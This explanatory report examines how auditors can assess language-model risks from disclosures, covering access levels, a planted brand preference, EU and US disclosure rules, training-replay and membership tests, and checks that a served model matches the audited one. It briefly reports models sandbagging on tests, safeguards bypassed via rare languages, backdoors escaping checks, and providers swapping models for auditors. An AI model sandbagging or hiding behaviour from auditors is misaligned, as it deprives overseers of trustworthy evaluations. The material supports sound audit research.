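# Can independent auditors assess a language model's risks from information about its composition and training?

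## What is an auditor given, and what must be inferred from it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Products such as ChatGPT run on language models, and businesses use these models to write software, screen job applicants and recommend things to buy. In an audit of a language model, someone who did not build it assesses the model, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. The auditor may be a private firm, a non-profit or a government institute.

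A developer could in principle give an independent auditor everything it has: the finished model, the text used to train it, the training records and the results of the developer's own tests. The auditor would still have to infer what the model will do once people use it, because nobody, including the developer, has a complete account of that. The auditor would then have to infer what harm might follow.

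### How developers make a language model

The developers of a language model write a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output resembles the examples they supply, whereas conventional programmers write the instructions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, describes the work as a series of stages. In the first, developers collect text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful or private material.

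Pre-training, the next stage, adjusts the model's weights. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units, arranged in layers, that make up the model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the probability of the actual next word is too low, the training program changes the weights slightly to raise it. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text plausibly but does not consistently answer questions.

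Post-training gives the model that habit and much of its manner. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Whoever marks the pairs influences the result, and the marker may be another language model.

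Users rarely interact with a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers add filters that block harmful requests or answers, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) and tools that let the model search or run programs. They keep changing these parts after release.

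An inventory of a model's composition has five items: its architecture (the layout of layers and connections), its weights, its training data, its training method, and the surrounding software and safeguards. The architecture and weights determine what the model computes. The training data and method explain why the weights have the values they do, but the finished model no longer uses the data or the method. The surrounding software changes what goes into the model and what comes out.

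### Why a readable model is still opaque

An auditor who has the weights can read every one of them and still be unable to tell what the model will do.

A bridge inspector who has the drawings and the grades of steel can calculate how much load each member will bear and compare that figure with a required margin. The inspector can rely on the laws of mechanics to link the design to its performance, and engineers have tested that link for a long time. Conventional source code has no equivalent theory, and faults can go unnoticed in long programs. But a programmer wrote each line to do something, and another programmer can usually work out what. If an online shop's ranking software gave one manufacturer an advantage, the advantage would come from an instruction or a table entry in the software.

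A language model's source code is of little help here, because it performs the same multiplications and additions whichever manufacturer the model favours. The difference is in the weights, which may number in the billions or trillions. An auditor will not find a single weight that stands for a brand or for a rule about it, because models spread information across many units at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers often cannot find which part of a model causes a behaviour or trace how a given input led to a given output. Interpretability techniques, which try to explain a model's internal workings, rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that an AI system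 will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

The training history does not close this gap. Developers train a model to predict the next word but want it to be accurate and helpful, and these aims only partly overlap. Safety training may also fail to carry over to situations it did not cover. For example, users have bypassed safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in the training data.

Opacity in this sense differs from secrecy. Developers know what data they used and which problems came up in their own tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Disclosure would give auditors that information, but it cannot give them an understanding of the model that the developers also lack.

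### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the vocabulary that later proposals for AI audits build on. It borrows "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and coins "outside-the-box".

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to send a model a few thousand harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word.

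White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular input) and the ability to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor may worry that a model answers differently after a user reveals that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can do this, the model probably has no such information to act on, which is stronger evidence than any number of harmless examples. The test is less useful when a probe succeeds, because the model may represent a user's politics without using that information.

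Outside-the-box access includes information about how a model was made and is used, such as data, code, documents, internal test results and deployment details. If an auditor learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, they have reason to test for that group's biases. Inspecting the data can also reveal problems directly. Casper and colleagues cite two earlier audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor who has only the documents cannot test it.

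Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on black-box access. There are so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. A finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. Auditors who see only the outside cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. A model's own explanation of an answer also tends to be a poor guide to how it reached that answer. Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied on a draft of the European Union's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.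 Their paper surveys techniques and argues from what each kind of access makes possible. They did not test how well auditors with different access to the same model perform, but other researchers have since run that experiment.

Later writers do not use the terms consistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and the process that produced the model in "white-box" access, but Casper and colleagues place both outside the box. A reader therefore has to check whether an auditor who reports "white-box access" has seen the training data.

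### A model that favours one brand

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, built a model with a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. They took a small open model, gave one copy a system prompt that expressed the preference, and trained a second copy, without that prompt, to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated subjects. They stopped training when the second copy showed the preference on the relevant topic but elsewhere mentioned the brand no more than the original model did.

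With black-box access, an auditor who already suspected a preference about soft drinks could establish it by asking about them. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this, which generates realistic questions from many kinds of customer, converts the free-form answers into lists of top choices and computes preference scores. But the auditor has to supply the topic. The Fanta model's text on other subjects looked like the unmodified original's, and no set of questions covers every product on sale.

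An auditor with white-box access to both the original and altered models does not need to guess. The training had left slight differences in word probabilities between the two, even on prompts unrelated to drinks. Talaei and colleagues trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on had too little capacity to copy every difference, so it kept mainly the most consistent ones. With it attached, the original model brought up Fanta openly enough for ordinary tests to detect. It helped that the researchers had the original model, which an auditor given only the finished weights would lack, and that they had planted the preference by a method similar to their add-on.

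Outside-the-box access gives a mixed result here. The training text did not praise Fanta, so an auditor could have read all of it and found nothing. A full record of the method would have included the system prompt that started the process, but even that is not a sure sign, since Talaei and colleagues also got their technique to work when the prompt never named the thing it was meant to promote.

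A model can have a preference that nobody planted. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) put questions about 42 product categories to 102 models. The typical answer was Nike when the models were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one and then pick. The usual answer changed like this in 26 of the categories. Parikh then examined three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. In a test that offered fixed lists of brands, the probability of the recommended brand over the well-known one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points at the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. Yet the brands hardly appeared in the data for that stage. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one family of models, a search for requests for advice in those 26 categories found three pairs in which the better answer put the recommended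 brand first, and one in which the worse answer did.

Parikh suspects that the preference came from the other language models that had judged the answers as better or worse. This guess has some support, because one of the three models moved about 8 points towards the brands its judge recommends. However, the paper is a single-author preprint, its search could not exclude indirect associations elsewhere in the data, and a different way of measuring put one model's change at a later stage of training. Even so, the copies saved between stages and the identity of the judge may be more useful to an auditor than the text of the training data.

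### From disclosure to risk

To judge a model's risk from disclosed material, an auditor must infer that the material is true and complete, that the model will therefore behave in certain ways, and that this behaviour creates a certain level of risk in actual use. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even when the other two are right.

Establishing that a disclosure is true resembles the work of a financial auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this verification, the confirmation of a specific claim, and distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or a company. They propose four levels of assurance, defined partly by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors largely accept a company's statements at face value. Auditors could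 rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which they consider infeasible today. Establishing that a disclosure is complete is harder than establishing that it is true. For example, the maker of the Fanta model could hand over all of its training text, unaltered, but leave out the system prompt.

Even when a disclosure is true, a model's opacity makes it hard to infer behaviour from it. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by testing the model directly, either from outside the company or from within it, as embedded evaluators do. But a test samples only some of the model's behaviour, and auditors must infer the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on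 standard tests still stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other experiments, models have sandbagged, which means performing below their real ability on a test.

A model's risk depends on four things that an auditor has to assess separately, so knowing its behaviour well is not enough to determine that risk.

| Part of risk | What it covers | In a model that favours one brand |
|---|---|---|
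| Capability | What the model can do | It can write fluent, persuasive product advice |
| Propensity | What the model tends to do when nobody forces it | It names the favoured brand where another would suit the customer as well |
| Safeguards | The measures around the model that prevent or limit harm | A separate program checks recommendations against prices and product tests |
| Deployment | Who uses the system, for what, and with which tools and permissions | A shopper reads the advice and may ignore it, or an automated agent places the order |

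The same weights can carry different risks in different products. Brundage and colleagues point out that changing a system prompt, filter or tool can materially alter what a model does. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside an agent that carries out many steps. A model with worrying tendencies may be fairly safe behind strong controls, but a thief who copies the weights can run them elsewhere without those controls. An auditor can also assess a company's best-known product correctly but miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

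The brand example shows how much judgement the last inference takes. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) notes that a model's preference may reflect a better product. The paper separates merit from familiarity by showing a model the same web page under a real brand and under an invented one, and the page ranks lower under the invented name. Parikh found that models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, against 15 per cent for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. Whether Anthropic's models harm anyone by recommending Claude depends on how good the alternatives are, how many people ask, and whether they act on the answer, which these figures don't measure.

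Safeguards need the same scrutiny, because a documented feature may have no effect in use. Web search, for example, could correct a model's ingrained preferences with current information, but only if the model searches. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the option to search while it answered the recommendation question in all 42 categories, and it answered every one from memory.

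## What do developers disclose, and how can an auditor check it?

An auditor can check only what a developer has recorded and agreed to hand over. Less than ten years ago, AI researchers began working out what developers should record, and the European Union could not fine companies for withholding that information until August 2026.

### Who can read what

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Whoever assembles a dataset would answer standard questions about why they collected it, where it came from and how they cleaned it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a short document for each finished model, giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Both proposals were voluntary. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a system card with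 each major model, which is much longer than the early model cards and mainly covers capability tests, safety tests and safeguards.

The EU's AI Act made part of this customary disclosure mandatory for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many purposes. According to a European Commission statement quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all such providers must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build products on their models, and must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

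Providers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use its Model Documentation Form. The form has entries for the model's architecture and size, the stages of its training, the computing power and energy used, where the training data came from, and how the developer selected and filtered it. Each entry is labelled for its intended reader, which may be the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream companies. Authorities receive their entries only on request, and the entries describe the training data but don't include it.

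The public summary contains less. Under the Commission's template, large providers need to name only the top tenth of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. For licensed and machine-generated data, a general description is often enough. A company can therefore comply fully with the template without naming most of the websites it used.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Neither requires a developer to describe its training data, although another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a general summary of it. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

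| Source | What the public can read | What authorities can get as well | What it covers about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content | Technical documentation, answers to formal requests, and access to the model for the AI Office's own tests | Main sources in the summary; origin, selection and filtering in the documentation |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | Reports of serious safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Nothing |
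| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing |
| System cards | Test results and safeguards, as the developer chooses | Nothing further | Often a paragraph or two |

The EU duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reviewed the few summaries that existed. Of the five assessed, four passed, and the one for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers found no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, supported the research, but anyone can easily check whether a summary has been published. Small teams had met the duty,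 which weakens the objection that it is too burdensome.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. Another asked developers, whom the Commission did not name, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, each request must include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Possible fines give companies a reason to answer fully, but the Office still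 has to find out when an answer is incomplete.

### How much companies make public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose to the public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

Thirty-four of the questions concern what went into making a company's flagship model. Twenty of these are about data, such as the five largest sources of licensed text or the instructions given to people who wrote examples, and nine are about computing power and its environmental impact. The mean score was 9.2 out of 34, and the median was 6. IBM earned all 34 points, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Nine companies named the firm that supplies their computing power, but none of the other 33 questions got a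 satisfactory answer from a large majority.

Companies have scored badly on data and computing power since the Index began. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they earned on average 20 per cent of the points for data and 17 per cent of those for computing power. The average for data rose to 34 per cent in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025, Wan and colleagues again found training data and computing power among the most opaque topics, along with how people use the models and the effects of that use. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing on questions about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

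The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 14 of 19 in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents and may have missed some disclosures, although every company could dispute its score. The scores also describe models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before the EU duties applied.

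A developer that lets anyone download its weights may still keep its data secret. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their weights, and they averaged 30 on the Index. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An auditor of such a model has full white-box access but no reliable account of its training.

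Companies disclose more about test results, but these are hard to interpret without the training data. A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader of a system card cannot tell how much of a score to discount.

The Index measures only what the public can read. A company with a low score could still show an auditor a great deal under a confidentiality agreement. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, explains that companies might prefer this because outside access can expose trade secrets, weaken the controls that prevent misuse and reveal personal data. The agency recommended vetting reviewers and monitoring what they do. It also thought access should depend on the question.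 Inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, but assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model may require the weights.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a model's complete weights and a large collection of text, and claims to have trained the model on that text. The auditor could train a new model on the text and compare the two, but this would cost as much as the original training. The weights would also not match exactly, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic accumulate during training.

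*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a less compute-intensive check. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. The auditor then looks for signs that training on the data reported between two checkpoints produced the change in weights.

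The developer first has to give up choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. For each item in the dataset, it computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the item changes. It combines these hashes with a small random number of its own into a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order. If the developer could choose these freely, it could train on a forbidden dataset and then search for a permitted one that appears to lead to the same weights. Because any change to the dataset now changes the starting weights and the order, the developer can search only by trial and error.

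The next step uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text a little better than similar text it has not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts each word. In their experiments, memorisation of a batch of data was highest at the checkpoint that came straight after it and then faded. The auditor samples 1 per cent of the data and checks that the peaks fall where the transcript puts them. A checkpoint that the developer made up has no such peak. If the developer skipped part of the data it claims to have used, too many of the sampled texts show no jump, and the auditor can estimate the largest share that could be missing.

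Finally, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large move suggests that something unreported happened in that segment, so the auditor retrains it from its first checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. Some difference is normal even when the developer's report is accurate, and repeated runs of the same training show how much to allow.

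Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained themselves, saving 18 checkpoints. They also tested the memorisation effect on public models with up to 1 billion weights. They then tried to cheat the method by joining the start of one training run to the end of another, but the weights jumped and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. When they hid the jump with invented checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the memorisation test. The method also detected segments where they had secretly left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

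Undeclared data was harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more text from the same source to one segment, or 5 per cent from a different source. The memorisation test missed both additions, because an auditor cannot test for text that the developer has not declared. The movement of the weights revealed both, and retraining the segment confirmed it. But they acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected. The developer could also hide the effect on the weights by dropping some declared texts to make room for the undeclared ones, although the memorisation test might then detect the omission.

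If no segment looks suspicious, the auditor can only retrain a random sample. If the developer tampered with nine of 18 segments, an auditor who retrains three has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the nine, but the chance falls to 17 per cent if the developer tampered with only one. Random sampling is therefore useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a company trained on a large forbidden dataset, but less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, whether they come from a small amount of data or a slight edit to the weights.

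The sampling tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of training, or about $1.3 million for a $100 million run, and retraining segments costs extra. The auditor also needs access to the developer's code and hardware that can reproduce the developer's results. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that few companies publish their code. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved the method secure, and invite others to try to break it.

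The check also does not cover reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training. The developer cannot fix the model's own answers in advance, so the rule about seeds does not apply.

A replay can also succeed when the training record is incomplete. Talaei and colleagues trained a model to favour Fanta by having it match word probabilities produced with a system prompt. If they had described this as ordinary training on the same text, a replay would have produced different weights and exposed the false claim. But if they had given the auditor the probabilities and withheld the system prompt, the most informative part of the record, the replay would have succeeded.

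### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An auditor without a training transcript can use membership inference, which looks for traces of a text in the finished model. It relies on models tending to predict text better if they were trained on it. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because models also predict clichés well.

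Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine several such measures and calculate how often the result would be wrong. They split a document into passages, compute the measures for each, and merge them into one score using a formula fitted to documents that the auditor knows were or were not in the training data. They then compare each passage's score with the scores of passages that were certainly not in the training data. They give extra weight to the few passages that seem most likely to have been in the training data when they calculate the document's score, because a plain average could hide them.

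The auditor also needs a separate set of whole documents that the developer did not use, and ranks the suspect document among them:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unused documents).

If a suspect document outscores all 99 unused ones, its *p*-value is 0.01. An auditor who flags documents as used only when their *p*-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag an unused one at most 1 per cent of the time. For a long list of suspects, Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when few documents look suspicious. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong, to a level the auditor chooses, and they chose 10 per cent. A further test can show that a whole collection differs from the unused documents, without identifying which documents were used.

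The results depended heavily on the stage of training. AUROC measures how well a test separates used from unused documents, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table's last column assumes that the developer used half of the suspect collection.

| Model and training data | AUROC | Used documents found at a 1% false-alarm rate | Used documents named, with false accusations limited to 10% |
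|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B: scientific papers in pre-training | 0.76 | 16% | Under 10% |
| Pythia-2.8B: synthetic text in fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.85 | 15% | Under a third |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: medical questions and answers in fine-tuning, two passes | 0.97 | 53% | About 75% |

For pre-training data, an auditor using this method can often tell that a collection contains documents used in training, but not which ones. When half of the scientific papers were in the training data, the collection test detected their use in about 75 per cent of trials with 30 papers and in nearly all trials with 100. Even when all the papers were in the training data, the auditor could identify only 11 to 13 per cent of them individually. Niu and colleagues suggest that texts used in few updates leave weak traces. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that memorisation peaks just after the model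 trains on a text and then fades. An auditor with the intermediate checkpoints may therefore do better than one with only the finished model, although neither paper tests this.

Scoring a passage takes little computing, because the model runs once and generates no text. Good comparison documents are harder to find. The mathematical guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with the suspect documents that the model did not train on, meaning that swapping the two would make no statistical difference. An auditor can be sure that a model did not train on texts written after its release, but these may differ from older texts in topic and style, and may score as less familiar for that reason alone. If the departure from exchangeability has size δ, the limits on error can rise by as much as δ. In the medical experiment, filling the comparison set with longer answers pushed false accusations above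 10 per cent when only a tenth of the suspects had been used in training.

The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to each word. Niu and colleagues call this black-box access, but Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box. To check fine-tuning data, the auditor also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning. The documents of known status may have to come from the developer, which is a problem if the developer is under suspicion.

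Membership inference can reveal an incomplete disclosure. If the test strongly indicates that the developer trained on a collection missing from its list, the auditor has good reason to ask for an explanation. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a collection was not used, because the test's guarantee limits false positives but not false negatives. Auditors can also test only the texts that the developer has mentioned or that someone has thought to check. The method works best on a specific question, such as whether the developer trained on the items in a published safety test.

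### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

A developer that refuses to show its weights or data to outsiders can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model on an input and produces a proof that the output came from the committed weights. If the developer used other weights, it has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

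The auditor can check such a proof quickly, but the developer has to do a lot of extra work to produce it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving a single run for each of 1,000 test questions would take over ten days on the same equipment. Long answers would take longer because each requires many runs.

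Proofs of training are further from practical use. Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic methods in 2023 and rejected them as too slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if each step took no longer to prove for a model twelve times the size.

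If such a proof became practical, it would rule out omissions that a replay can miss. A developer that proved every step, from random starting weights to the finished model, could not have trained on even one undeclared text during that run. This would be the strongest evidence of completeness that any of these methods could offer, but it covers only the computation. An auditor who never sees the data learns only what the developer chooses to prove about it. The developer could also commit to text that another model wrote without disclosing how that model came to write it.

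Test results have a similar weakness. A developer could run ten safety tests, prove that it reported three of them correctly, and never mention the other seven. The auditor would need to choose the tests, or at least see a log of every test the developer ran.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audit is of little use if the company serves its customers a different model from the one audited. An auditor who can inspect the file on the company's servers can check that it is the same model by comparing hashes, since identical files have identical hashes. Companies filling in the EU's documentation form are asked for this kind of evidence where it is available. With a hosted service, the auditor usually sees only the model's answers, which vary between requests even when the model is the same.

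Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested this by checking whether two samples of text came from the same source. The auditor gives the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how similar the answers are within and between the two groups. If the model is the same, shuffling answers between the groups should barely change this measurement. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected altered versions of a model 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. They also tested 31 public services that offered Meta's Llama models, with up to 70 billion weights, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

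A difference does not prove fraud, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and a new system prompt or filter can also change its answers. Even an innocent change, though, can mean that earlier test results no longer apply. The test needs only a few queries, but it also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An auditor can easily get one for an open model but needs the developer's help for a closed one.

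If the test finds no difference, the auditor knows only that the answers were alike on those prompts at that time. A model with a backdoor could pass if none of the prompts contained the trigger. A company that recognised the auditor's account could also send the auditor's questions to the audited model and everyone else's to another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle substitutions and random mixing of two models. Word probabilities give stronger evidence, but many services do not supply them. The paper suggests using secure hardware, in which the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the surrounding system.

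### Looking for what the developer left out

An auditor who suspects an omission needs evidence from a source other than the developer, such as a supplier's records of computing power. Most of the companies in the Transparency Index name their supplier, and an auditor with permission could compare the supplier's bills with the training runs that the developer declared. A hidden pre-training run would leave a large gap between the two, but a fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples would probably be hard to distinguish from the company's routine experiments.

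Employees and contractors may know about the small runs. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an anonymous channel that the AI Office has opened for people with a professional connection to a provider. They can write to a secure inbox in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel if they suspect that the provider has broken its documentation duties.

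Such a tip can make the technical checks more useful. If an engineer reports that a fine-tuning dataset is missing from the record, the auditor can demand the dataset and run a membership test on it. Niu and colleagues got their best results on fine-tuning data.

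## What can be predicted from a model's training data and training method?

Researchers can use a reliable record of a model's training to forecast quite accurately how well the model will predict text. They can also forecast its scores on some tests of ability, but with many exceptions. Forecasts of how a model will tend to behave are much less developed.

### Predicting loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted this one:

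L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is that from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the five constants from small models, then put in the N and D of a larger model to predict its loss.

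The constants need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

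Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Training it took about as much computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights but only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests. But the formula's only inputs are the number of weights and the number of training tokens, which don't show what the text was about. Its constants also depend on the kind of model and text, so an auditor would need the results of the developer's own small runs to fit new ones.

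Newer methods use more of the training record. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, gave the settings and results of past training runs to TabPFN, a general-purpose program for making predictions from tables of numbers. Their most demanding test was a forecast for the Marin Hero Run, the public training of a model with about 535 billion weights. They fixed the forecast on 25 August 2026, when the run was 3.84 per cent complete. By 24 September, the run had produced 14 more measurements. The forecast was off by 0.022 on average, against 0.058 for the project's own scaling law, and all 14 measurements fell within the forecast's 90 per cent range.

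By then, though, the run was less than 15 per cent complete. The forecast also relied on five early measurements from the run. When Li and Liu used only the records of four smaller models, the average error rose to 0.079, which was higher than the error from the project's own law. An auditor who wants to repeat this forecast should therefore ask for the training log as well as the planned settings.

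### Why abilities are harder to predict

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any one ability. Two models could have the same loss even if one were better at chemistry and the other at law.

Converting probabilities into test scores also makes prediction harder. A larger model might give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3, compared with a smaller model's 0.2, but still get the question wrong because it gave a wrong answer 0.4. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research showing that each step from probabilities to accuracy weakens the link between a model's scale and its score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) adds that loss is hard to translate into outcomes that matter to society, such as effects on jobs or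 harm to people.

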